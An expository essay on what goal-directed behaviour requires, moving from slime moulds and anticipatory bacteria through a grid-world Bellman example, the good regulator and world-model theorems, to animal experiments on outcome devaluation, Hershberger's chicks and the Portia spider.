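If two equally wide tubes join the same two points and one is twice as long, the longer tube carries half as much fluid as the shorter one. *PhysarumSpreader* explains that a tube carrying more fluid grows wider, which lowers its resistance and lets it carry still more. The shorter tube therefore widens at each step while the longer one shrinks, and this positive feedback continues until one route dominates.

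Each stretch of tube responds only to the fluid passing through it. But the length of the whole route affects the flow at every point along it, so these local responses can depend on the route's length even though no part of the organism has to measure it.

*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, argues that building an exploratory network and then improving the path is analogous to path planning in autonomous machines. The results are similar, but the slime mould compares real tubes that it has already grown, not modelled ones. It has to occupy every corridor before it can abandon the bad ones.

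The slime mould also seems to use its surroundings as a memory. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, the slime it leaves behind may help it avoid places it has already explored. Argentine ants, which lay scent trails, solved the same maze as the slime mould and switched to the next shortest path when experimenters blocked the shortest one.

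### Preparing for what usually comes next

Some microbes go further and prepare for conditions that have not yet arrived. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it warms to about 37 degrees, and later, in the gut, oxygen falls sharply. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008) imitated this journey in the laboratory, in an experiment described in *The cognitive cell*. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* reports that a rise in temperature produces a pattern of gene activity typical of low oxygen. Warming alone should not have this effect if the bacteria only respond to each change when it comes.

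*Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* reports that the responses to heat and low oxygen became uncoupled when bacteria evolved in the laboratory under repeated heat shocks with plenty of oxygen. This is evidence against the idea that heat switches on the genes for low oxygen for some unavoidable chemical reason. The paper also reports that low oxygen switches on the genes for heat, which is harder to explain as preparation because the bacteria encounter the warmth first.

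Mitchell and colleagues (2009) had stronger evidence, because the links they found ran in only one direction, while a general alarm response would be expected to work in both. As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it meets the sugars lactose and maltose, in that order. Lactose switched on some of the genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on those for lactose. Similarly, stresses typical of early fermentation made yeast resistant to later ones, but the later stresses did not protect it against the early ones. The evidence in *E. coli* is still thin, since only two earlier studies had reported such anticipation in that species, according to *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*.

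When one of these bacteria becomes warm, it switches on genes that will help it when oxygen falls. It inherited this response from ancestors that survived better because they had it. The cell does not predict the fall in oxygen or work out what would happen if it did nothing, because past selection has already linked warmth to the right genes. Its behaviour is still a reaction to a present signal, even though it suits future conditions.

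Cyanobacteria are a harder case because they have an internal daily clock. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes how some of them step up their machinery for capturing nitrogen just before dark, because the oxygen from daytime photosynthesis would interfere with it. The clock forecasts nightfall, but as with Kelvin's tide predictor, the event it forecasts is one the cell cannot change, and the cell does not use the forecast to compare possible actions.

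Preparation of this kind helps only under certain conditions. *Biological Prescience* points out that in an unchanging world there would be nothing to anticipate, and that an unreliable signal can lead an organism to prepare for the wrong thing. Anticipation helps most when the organism responds slowly, because if it waits until the change arrives, it may start responding too late.

### The physical price of reaching the same end

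A system that reaches the same end from many starting points must pass information about where it started into its surroundings, even if it never looks ahead. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, derives this from the reversibility of the basic laws of physics. Suppose a ball is equally likely to start in any of eight places and always ends up in the same one. You can't tell from its final position where it began, so the ball has lost three bits of information. But under reversible laws, two different states of the whole world can never become the same state, so the three bits must still exist outside the ball, perhaps in the motion of the molecules around it.

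Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. If we ignore the demon, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to record where each molecule was to work the door. As long as it has blank memory, it can in principle do this without using energy. Once the memory is full, it has to erase something, and erasing a bit requires at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

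The bacterium has the same problem, since its methyl tags keep overwriting their record of the recent past. It can keep going because it takes in orderly food molecules and gives off heat and simpler waste. Samengo concludes that any system that keeps reaching its goal needs metabolism in this broad sense, whether or not it is alive. A real cell uses far more energy on swimming alone than the minimum required per bit.

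Samengo also makes the bolder claim that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls, where entropy measures how many different states the system might be in. Whether it falls depends on where the observer draws the system's borders. If we count the demon's memory as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and the goal disappears. The claim seems too broad, because it would give a pond on a cold night the goal of turning into ice. Samengo answers that observers ascribe purposes only when doing so helps them predict things with little effort and the order has no obvious source. That may explain why nobody ascribes a goal to the pond, but it describes our habits rather than the difference between a pond and a bacterium. The argument about the resources required does not depend on this bolder claim.

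### Where local signals fail

A cell at a small peak in attractant concentration is stuck there unless random tumbling happens to carry it to a higher peak. Tumbling also helps cells in soft agar, a gel full of dead ends, because they have to change direction to escape.

Even when there is only one peak, a bacterium can't steer towards it if the signal disappears and the concentration is the same everywhere around the cell. The tags adjust to that concentration within about ten seconds, the cell returns to its resting tumble rate, and it wanders at random. A person who loses sight of a shop can still walk towards it, but the bacterium has kept no record of where it was going.

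The signal may also remain when what it used to indicate is gone. A bacterium warmed in a well-aired flask prepares for an oxygen shortage that never comes. Attractants can mislead in the same way, since swimming towards them is useful only because they usually come with food. In Mattingly and colleagues' 2021 experiments, *E. coli* swam up a gradient of methyl-aspartate, a chemical that resembles aspartate but that the cells can't digest.

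## What does reaching a distant goal require beyond that?

Any system that always takes the step that looks best from its current position can get stuck, like a bacterium on a peak that isn't the highest. A small grid illustrates what such a system lacks.

### A dead end on a grid

An agent on a five-by-five board starts in column 1, row 3, written (1,3), and its goal is (5,3), at the other end of the row. It moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down. Walls fill (3,2), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4), forming a pocket that opens towards the start.

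Suppose the agent always takes the step that most reduces its straight-line distance to the goal. It starts four cells away, moves to (2,3), which is three cells away, and then to (3,3), which is two. It is now stuck at a local optimum, because walls block three sides and the only open cell, (2,3), is further from the goal.

The agent could instead go round by row 1 or row 5. The shortest routes take eight moves: four to the right, two away from row 3 and two back to it. Both moves away from row 3 increase the straight-line distance, so an agent that accepts only moves that reduce it never makes them. Some of the shortest routes also begin with a move to (2,3), so the agent's first move was not necessarily a mistake.

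Working backwards from the goal reveals these routes. The goal gets a 0, and every open cell next to it gets a 1. Every unmarked open cell next to a 1 then gets a 2, and so on until the board is full. Each number is the cell's true distance, the fewest moves from there to the goal.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
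| Row 3 | 8 (start) | 7 | 8 | wall | 0 (goal) |
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The pocket at (3,3) has an 8, the same as the start. The agent's two moves halved its straight-line distance to the goal but did not shorten the remaining walk.

The agent can instead use these numbers, always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest one. All three open neighbours of the start have a 7, so it can take any of them. If it goes to (2,3), it next moves up or down to a 6, because the pocket has an 8. From there it follows the numbers down to 0. If someone puts it in the pocket, it backs out. It still looks only one cell ahead, but it now succeeds because it follows a better number.

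### The Bellman equation

The backward calculation works because the true distance D of any cell s other than the goal is one more than that of its best neighbour:

D(s) = 1 + min D(s′), with D(goal) = 0

Here s′ stands for each open neighbour of s in turn. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed the general form in the 1950s. It also covers actions with uncertain results and outcomes that differ in worth:

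V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The value function V measures how good the expected future is from each state. The immediate reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a), and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all the states the action might lead to. The number γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. On the grid, every move has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, so the value of a cell is minus its true distance.

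V(s′) already accounts for everything that happens after the next state, so an agent with the right value function can choose the best action by looking only one step ahead, however distant the goal. It still needs to know where each action leads, for example that moving up from (2,3) takes it to (2,2). If its table instead gives a value for each action in each state, it doesn't need to know even this and can just take the action with the highest value.

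Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for worlds in which moves sometimes fail. They also work backwards from the goal, linking each state to one that is a step closer and storing the action most likely to make that step. The agent needs no memory of where it has been. It looks up the action for its current state, and if the move fails, it looks up the action for the state it ends up in. If the world has finitely many states and every state can be reached from every other, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

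### What worked out the gradient?

Planning turns a distant goal into a local gradient that an agent can follow one step at a time. An observer who sees an agent take the right next step each time therefore can't tell whether it is looking ahead. Agents that behave this way can differ in how the gradient they follow came about.

The physical world can produce one. Suppose the goal cell holds a lump of sugar, water fills the open cells, and the sugar breaks down at a steady rate everywhere. Every open cell except the goal loses some sugar to breakdown. Once the concentrations have settled, each of these cells must therefore gain more sugar from its neighbours than it loses to them, so at least one neighbour must have a higher concentration. This means there are no false peaks, and an agent that climbs the concentration will leave the pocket and reach the goal. The sugar's diffusion around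 the walls guides the agent, much as the flow of fluid guides a slime mould to the short route.

Natural selection can do the same. If generations of animals had lived on this board, those born with a tendency to turn aside in column 2 would have reached the food more often, and their descendants would turn there without knowing what lay beyond. An animal that had run the maze many times might instead have learned how good each cell was from the results of its earlier runs. An agent with a map could also fill in the numbers itself just before setting off.

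All of these agents might make the same eight moves, but only the one with the map works out what its moves would lead to as it chooses them. The difference shows if someone removes the wall at (4,3), which opens a straight route of four moves. Sugar spreads through the gap and the gradient changes by itself. The animals with inherited or learned responses keep taking the long route until selection or further experience corrects them. The agent with the map can take the short route as soon as it learns that the wall has gone.

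### What a simulation needs

LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* describes agents that represent a desired state, compare it with the present one and plan how to reach it. On a fully mapped board, an agent can plan with Dijkstra's algorithm, which spreads out from one cell much as the numbers above did, or with A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which cells to examine first. A* can safely use the straight-line distance that trapped the simple agent because it also counts the moves needed to reach each cell and, when it finds a dead end, goes back to other cells it has noted. It does all this before the agent moves.

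An agent with a perfect map but no representation of a goal could work out where any series of moves would lead, yet would have no reason to prefer one destination to another.

An agent with a goal but no model can only learn where its moves lead by making them. If it steps to a random open neighbour each time, it will eventually reach (5,3), but this takes an average of about 105 moves from the start instead of eight. On a board with a cliff, it might not survive the search. A wrong model also causes trouble, since an agent whose map leaves out the wall at (4,3) will plan the straight route and walk into the pocket.

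The agent also has to evaluate what it simulates. This is easy when every simulation reaches the goal, because the agent can count the moves. But if it can look only a few moves ahead, it must judge the cells where its simulations stop, and straight-line distance is a poor measure of how good they are. From the pocket, the agent would have to look seven moves ahead to find a cell closer to the goal in a straight line than the one it was in.

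Finally, the agent needs some way to keep to its chosen course. Suppose it reaches (2,2) on its way round, then loses its plan and goes back to judging by straight-line distance. The planned step to (2,1) now looks worse than returning to (2,3), and from there the pocket looks better still. The agent could avoid this by remembering the plan or by keeping the table of true distances, which shows at every cell on the route that carrying on is better. Commitment to a plan therefore matters most when recalculating the values at each step would take too much computation, or when the agent's judgement is likely to waver on the way.

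### Does successful control require a model?

The sugar-climbing agent reaches its goal without a model. Yet a well-known theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to rule this out. One of the paper's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, and the regulator, here part of the hunter's brain, must respond so that the shot still hits.

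They first call a regulator good if it keeps the outcome within a desired set. For the proof they switch to a different standard, under which regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, so that the outcomes vary as little as they can. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. The proof then runs as follows:

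1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. Shifting probability from one response to the other could then make the outcomes more predictable, which would lower the entropy.
3. An optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.
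4. It can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest without doing any worse.

This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that follows such a rule as a model of the system. They conclude that anyone who designs a regulator must model the system, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

The title claims more than this. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators work just as well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A worse problem is that the rule may assign the same response to every state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator of the simplest kind, but it doesn't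 model anything, including the location of the hole.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One commenter objected to the use of entropy, arguing that if a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish and a regulator can only sometimes prevent it, the regulator gets the most predictable outcome by doing nothing. Another replied that Conant and Ashby only meant keeping outcomes regular, not making them good. Wentworth pointed out that getting the best expected outcome can be restated as minimising entropy, but agreed that the original proof does not work for the restated problem.

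A thermostat predicts nothing, so it lacks the kind of model that planning requires. People still cite the theorem as conclusive, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts it and counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

Conant and Ashby's argument about timing is stronger. A regulator that responds only to errors has to let an error happen first. They describe a cow with a sensitive thermometer in its brain. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature there rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body starts producing heat before its core has cooled. This is better than waiting for the error, but it requires only a link between cold skin and extra heat.

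### Models of disturbances

In the 1970s control engineers developed a stricter result, the internal model principle. Wonham (2018), one of its originators, presents it as an answer to whether perfect regulation requires error feedback and an internal model. The methyl tags in *E. coli* are a simple example, because their number stays at its new level after the error has gone, so they keep compensating for the attractant. If the disturbance rose and fell like a tide, a controller would need a part that could produce the same rhythm by itself.

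As Thobani explains, the principle assumes that regulation eventually becomes perfect and that the controller then runs on its own, with no error signal to correct it. It also assumes that the source of the disturbance determines the state of everything else, and that one could in principle use the controller's states over time to work out how the source began. Different states of the source therefore always go with different states of the controller, which excludes the fixed putter.

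Thobani thinks the definition of a model is still too broad, and gives the example of a bicycle with a suspension spring. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the front wheel, and on level ground its length stays the same. By the definition, the spring therefore counts as an internal model of the terrain, although it predicts nothing about the road ahead. He argues that a real model must make predictions about what it represents, and that the agent must be able to use them.

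A controller that meets his standard might still be unable to plan. The principle concerns a model of the disturbance, and such a model, like Kelvin's tide predictor, may leave out the effects of the agent's own actions.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The observer chooses a set of good combinations of agent state and environment state that lead only to combinations in the same set. When the agent is in a given state, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. If the whole system starts in the set, it never leaves, so these beliefs are always true.

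By this standard, a system needs very little to count as having a model. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can credit it with a single belief that never changes, roughly that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

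### Many goals instead of one

Regulators in these theorems have one fixed task, which is one reason so little can count as a model. In Wentworth's repaired theorem, an agent receives information about a system, stores some of it, and only later finds out which task it has to do. If every difference in the system would change the best action in some task, the agent has to store everything its early information revealed about the system.

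In the grid, the number of tasks matters because the table of distances to (5,3) does not help an agent reach (1,1). To be able to reach any of the 20 open cells, the agent would need either 20 such tables or a map from which it could work out any of them.

Richens and colleagues turn this into a theorem about agents that pursue many goals. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions available, and faces fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

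A goal can be to reach some state at once, in the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals or a choice between sequences. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal with at most n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

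√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by no more than about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or succeeds more often.

In the proof, this information comes from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a sticking door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent achieves its goal if it first steps left and the door then opens on at most r of the next 100 pushes, or if it first steps right and the door then opens on more than r. An optimal agent chooses whichever outcome is more likely. It steps right when r is below 70 and left when r is 70 or more, so the value of r at which it switches reveals how often the door opens.

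Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the assumptions, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it only has to bring about results immediately after its first action, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities of those results. To open a door at the next step, the agent only needs to know that pushing works better than the alternatives. It can choose correctly without knowing whether pushing works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

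The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show the agent uses this information to plan. In principle, an agent could have a stored response for every goal, and an outsider could reconstruct the world from those responses even though the agent never simulated anything. In practice, such an agent would soon run out of storage, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent that can handle them all must have some compact way of producing its responses. A model is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference beyond the theorem.

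Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is less than a half. The limit is needed because an agent that only has to do half as well as possible could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. He also extends it to agents that see only part of the world. Strangely, it applies even to an agent that sees nothing, because the goals concern the real state of the world and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

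His proof also shows that these goals require little navigation. They have no deadline, so after making its first choice the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, since it will eventually get back to the door. It has to know the odds but doesn't have to find a route. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the result false. On the grid, a deadline would distinguish the planner, which takes eight moves, from the random walker, which takes 105.

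*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is more cautious, suggesting only that agents with many tasks in many environments may benefit from learning predictive models. Adapting to changes in the environment does seem to take more knowledge than handling new goals. Richens and colleagues argue that it takes strictly more, and they cite an earlier proof that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned which things in its world cause which. None of this applies to an agent that only ever has to reach (5,3) on a board that stays the same, since it needs only a table of 20 numbers.

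## How can an experiment tell a reaction from the pursuit of a goal?

As with the agents on the grid, watching an animal reliably find food does not show whether it knows what its actions lead to or only has responses that work well where it lives.

When a predator comes near its young, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and draws the predator away. As Okasha recounts, Carolyn Ristau found that this display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves, and she concluded that the plover wants to lead the predator away from the young. That may be true, but natural selection could also have given plovers a set of responses to a predator's position that has the same effect, since birds that performed the display well would have lost fewer chicks.

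A similar doubt applies to domestic chicks, which can get round a barrier to rejoin other chicks. They may be keeping a goal in mind after losing sight of it, but Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) point out that they might instead wander until they happen to pass the end of the barrier, and then follow the sounds and smells of their cagemates.

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that a single performance cannot be interpreted, so researchers have to study how an animal responds to a whole class of situations. The most useful situations are those where an action no longer has its usual result, or where the result no longer has its usual value.

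### Two criteria

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend a standard they set out in 1990. They would explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends both on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome now.

Suppose a man goes to the kitchen every morning at eleven for a biscuit. One day his wife tells him she has moved the biscuit tin to the study. If he understands this and still goes to the kitchen, his walk fails the first criterion. On another day he has a toothache and wants nothing sweet. If he goes to the tin anyway, his walk fails the second criterion.

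*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes contingency degradation, the usual test of the first criterion. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then starts giving it the same food whether or not it presses. Rats press less once pressing makes no difference, which suggests that they had learned what pressing does, although the free food might also reduce pressing by making them less hungry. A harsher version avoids that problem by reversing the relation, so that the usual action prevents the animal from getting the food.

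### The chicks and the retreating food cup

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight 2.44-metre runway. The chicks had already learned to eat from a stationary cup. In the test, photocells tracked each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup whenever the chick moved.

For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so walking towards the cup widened the gap by the distance walked, and walking away narrowed it by the same amount. If such a chick started 10 centimetres from the cup and walked 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres away and the gap grew to 15. If the chick instead walked 10 centimetres away, the cup followed for 20 centimetres and caught up with it. For the other 20 chicks, the controls, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by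 walking towards it.

For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. The controls succeeded on 94 per cent of trials when everything moved and on 99 per cent when only the cup did. The chicks that had to walk away succeeded on 22 and 35 per cent. On the last day Hershberger also ran trials with the machinery switched off, and every group reached the food at least 96 per cent of the time. The chicks that had failed were therefore hungry enough and able to walk well enough to reach it.

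The simplest conclusion is that when a chick walks towards food, it isn't doing so because it knows this will get it the food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a chick might reasonably go on believing that approaching food works if it still seemed to work about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the case of a pigeon that pecked at a light which had regularly signalled food. The experimenter then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. Pecking died out because the light no longer came before food. Once the pigeon had stopped, the light signalled food again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

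If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should not have made it start again. This is a strong argument about the pigeon, but the chicks did not clearly show the same cycle. When only the cup moved, each chick improved and then got worse. Hershberger attributes this to a strip of glitter tape that marked where chick and cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape and eat there, but with practice they began turning to the cup too early, and it moved away from them.

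### A missing goal or an overriding reflex?

Hershberger thought the chicks did have a goal, which was to make the cup loom larger in their view. He thought a chick's legs automatically act to close the gap between what it sees and what it aims to see. Walking normally narrows this gap (negative feedback), but in his apparatus it widened the gap (positive feedback). On this account, the chick pursues a goal but can't choose the movements that serve it.

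Alternatively, the chick may know what to do, but an inborn response may prevent it from doing so. A cyclist whose handlebars turn the wheel the wrong way will probably fall off, although she knows how they work and wants to stay upright, because her practised movements are too quick for her knowledge to correct. Chicks have a strong tendency to approach food, which they need not have learned from the results of approaching it. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) put food and water directly into chicks' mouths from hatching, so the chicks never had to approach either. The chicks still approached and pecked at a lighted key that signalled food or water, but not at one that signalled sand.

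One of Hershberger's birds, Chick No. 3, supports the idea that the sight of the cup sets off a response that overrides what a chick has learned. He was in the group whose whole surroundings moved, yet he succeeded in 54 of his last 60 trials. He faced the side wall with his head held high, stepped sideways until the glitter tape was in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. If he lowered it too soon or too late, he saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did.

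He may have learned only a reaction, roughly "step left until the tape appears". To find out whether he stepped left for the food, an experimenter would have to make the food worthless to him and see whether he still did it.

Okasha thinks the first criterion is too strict. An animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new relation between its actions and their results. If so, the chicks' failure is weaker evidence that they lack goals than that they have trouble changing how they pursue them.

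### Making the food unwelcome

The second criterion has a more convincing test, called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control rats an aversion to the other food. Experiments of this kind typically create the aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

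The second food matters because illness alone might make a rat press less. The two groups had acquired aversions to different foods, and a later test confirmed that these aversions were about equally strong.

The rat must also get no food during the final test. If it did, it could press out of habit, get a pellet that now disgusted it, and learn from that result to press less, without having to foresee anything. Without food, the rat can't learn this way and has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

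This test also distinguishes a prediction from a stored value. Suppose the rat had only learned that pressing the lever is good, as an agent on the grid might learn from earlier runs how good each cell is. The illness would change how much the rat valued the pellets but not the value it had stored for pressing, so it would keep pressing until it got a bad pellet.

In another form of the test, a rat learns two actions that produce different rewards, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one reward. If the rat were merely less hungry or less lively, it should do less of both actions, but if it knows which action produces which reward, it should mainly cut back on the one that produces the reward it has just had. Rats can make this distinction even when the rewards differ only in a minor flavour. In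 one set of experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses that produced differently flavoured drinks. When the experimenters paired one flavour with illness, the rats made fewer of the responses that had produced it.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may not have changed what the animal wants. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found no detectable drop in how much rats pressed for food pellets when they were less hungry, unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in that state. Similarly, Heyes and Dickinson report that a change from hunger to thirst affected what rats worked for only if they had previously tried the pellets and the sugar water while thirsty. A rat apparently has to learn what a food or drink is worth to it in a given state by consuming it in that state. An experimenter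 who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rat's pressing had no goal.

### When practice removes the goal

Christopher Adams found in 1982 that the result also depends on how long a rat has practised. Rats that had pressed for food 100 times pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had pressed 500 times kept pressing about as much as before, even though they had the aversion too. By this test, the pressing had become a habit with practice, meaning a response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

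An experimenter therefore cannot judge whether an action is goal-directed in this stricter sense from the species or the look of the action, or from the amount of practice alone. Rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value if the amount of food depends on the number of presses. They lose this sensitivity more readily if a press produces food only after some time has passed, so that pressing faster brings hardly any more.

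Having a choice during training also seems to matter. In one experiment, children learned two actions that each played a different video clip, and then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Children who had trained by choosing between the two actions then avoided the action that played that clip, while those who had trained on one action at a time used both equally. Someone who performs a single action steadily may no longer experience what happens when she doesn't perform it, and so lose track of what it causes.

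### The missing human habits

Evidence for the same effect of practice in adults is mixed, even though adults have plenty of habits. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for longer in a laboratory kept responding for a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Others have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to induce habits experimentally in people, although many experiments with rats have succeeded.

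Later experiments have not found the effect either. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reported an experiment that used money instead of food and was preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plan in advance. Longer training again made no difference. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding prevented the reward, and also failed to find the effect.

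There are two competing explanations for the failures. Some researchers think that people form habits so quickly in these tasks that even short training brings the habits to full strength, so longer training can't strengthen them. *The evaluation of devaluation* proposes that much of the apparently habitual behaviour is actually goal-directed. An experimenter can't force people to eat until they are sick of a food, some may be embarrassed to overeat, and others may be unsure what the task is for. If people still value the food, or think the experimenter wants them to go on, they have a goal in continuing to respond.

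The second explanation seems to me the more worrying for the method, but it does not show that practice leaves people's responses unchanged.

 

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes people who practised one set of responses much more than another and then had to switch between the two. The extra practice made them more likely to give the more familiar responses when they answered within about half a second to a second, but this effect largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. A person can therefore have a habit and still pass a devaluation test if she has enough time to override it.

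### A wasp and a spider

Writers on animal minds have often cited a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as proof that insect behaviour is rigid. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual account, she will repeat this endlessly.

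The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the behaviour in the nineteenth century, moved one wasp's cricket about forty times. But he also observed wasps that took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story through the later literature and found that it went beyond the observations. Results had always been mixed, and the wasps did not usually repeat the behaviour endlessly.

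Even the true version of the story gives little evidence about goals, because nobody in it changes what the cricket is worth to the wasp or what inspecting achieves. A wasp might keep inspecting because the cricket at the entrance triggers the next step, or because a burrow left open for another minute is worth checking again. She might stop because she saw that inspecting was pointless, or because her response weakened with repetition.

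*Cognitive ethology past present and speculations on the future* (1993) discusses the biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on digger wasps, which learn the landmarks around their nests. When he moved the landmarks, the wasps searched in the wrong place. They had learned where to go, but they still depended on a present cue.

The jumping spider *Portia*, a harder case, hunts other spiders and often takes a long detour to reach them. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let these spiders look at their prey and at two routes, only one of which led to it. The spiders could no longer see the prey once they set off, but they chose the right route more often than the wrong one. A bacterium that lost its signal in this way would soon have wandered at random.

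Okasha, drawing on the psychologist Louise Barrett, says that the spider is following a rule of thumb rather than planning. Whether it sees horizontal lines determines which way it moves at each moment, and the rule happens to lead it along the most direct route.

This rule explains how a spider could find its way without a map, but not fully what happens before it leaves. If the rule guides the spider's eyes while it is still scanning, the spider picks a route in advance and must keep some trace of that choice after the prey disappears. It would still be comparing routes it can see, much as the slime mould compares tubes it has grown, and would not need to predict what would follow from taking each one. An experimenter could test the rule by arranging lines that lead the eye along a route the spider can't walk. If the spider still set off along it, the lines would be guiding its choice.

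### What complex reactions could still explain

A sceptic could similarly argue that the sight of the lever reminds a rat of the pellets, and that this memory makes it feel sick and press less, even if it doesn't know what pressing does. Using a lever and a chain doesn't rule this out, because each could remind the rat of the food it delivers. A better test uses a single pole that the rat pushes left for one food and right for the other. The pole looks the same either way, so a bad association with the sight of it can't explain why a rat pushes less in only one direction.

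If the rat passes that test, it must have linked each movement to its outcome, and the outcome's current value must affect which movement it makes. This is a model in the sense used here, though perhaps a very small one. It covers one step, and the test does not show that the rat could link several steps. To test that, an experimenter would have to change something further along the route, like the missing wall on the grid, and see whether the animal altered its first move before it had tried the new route.

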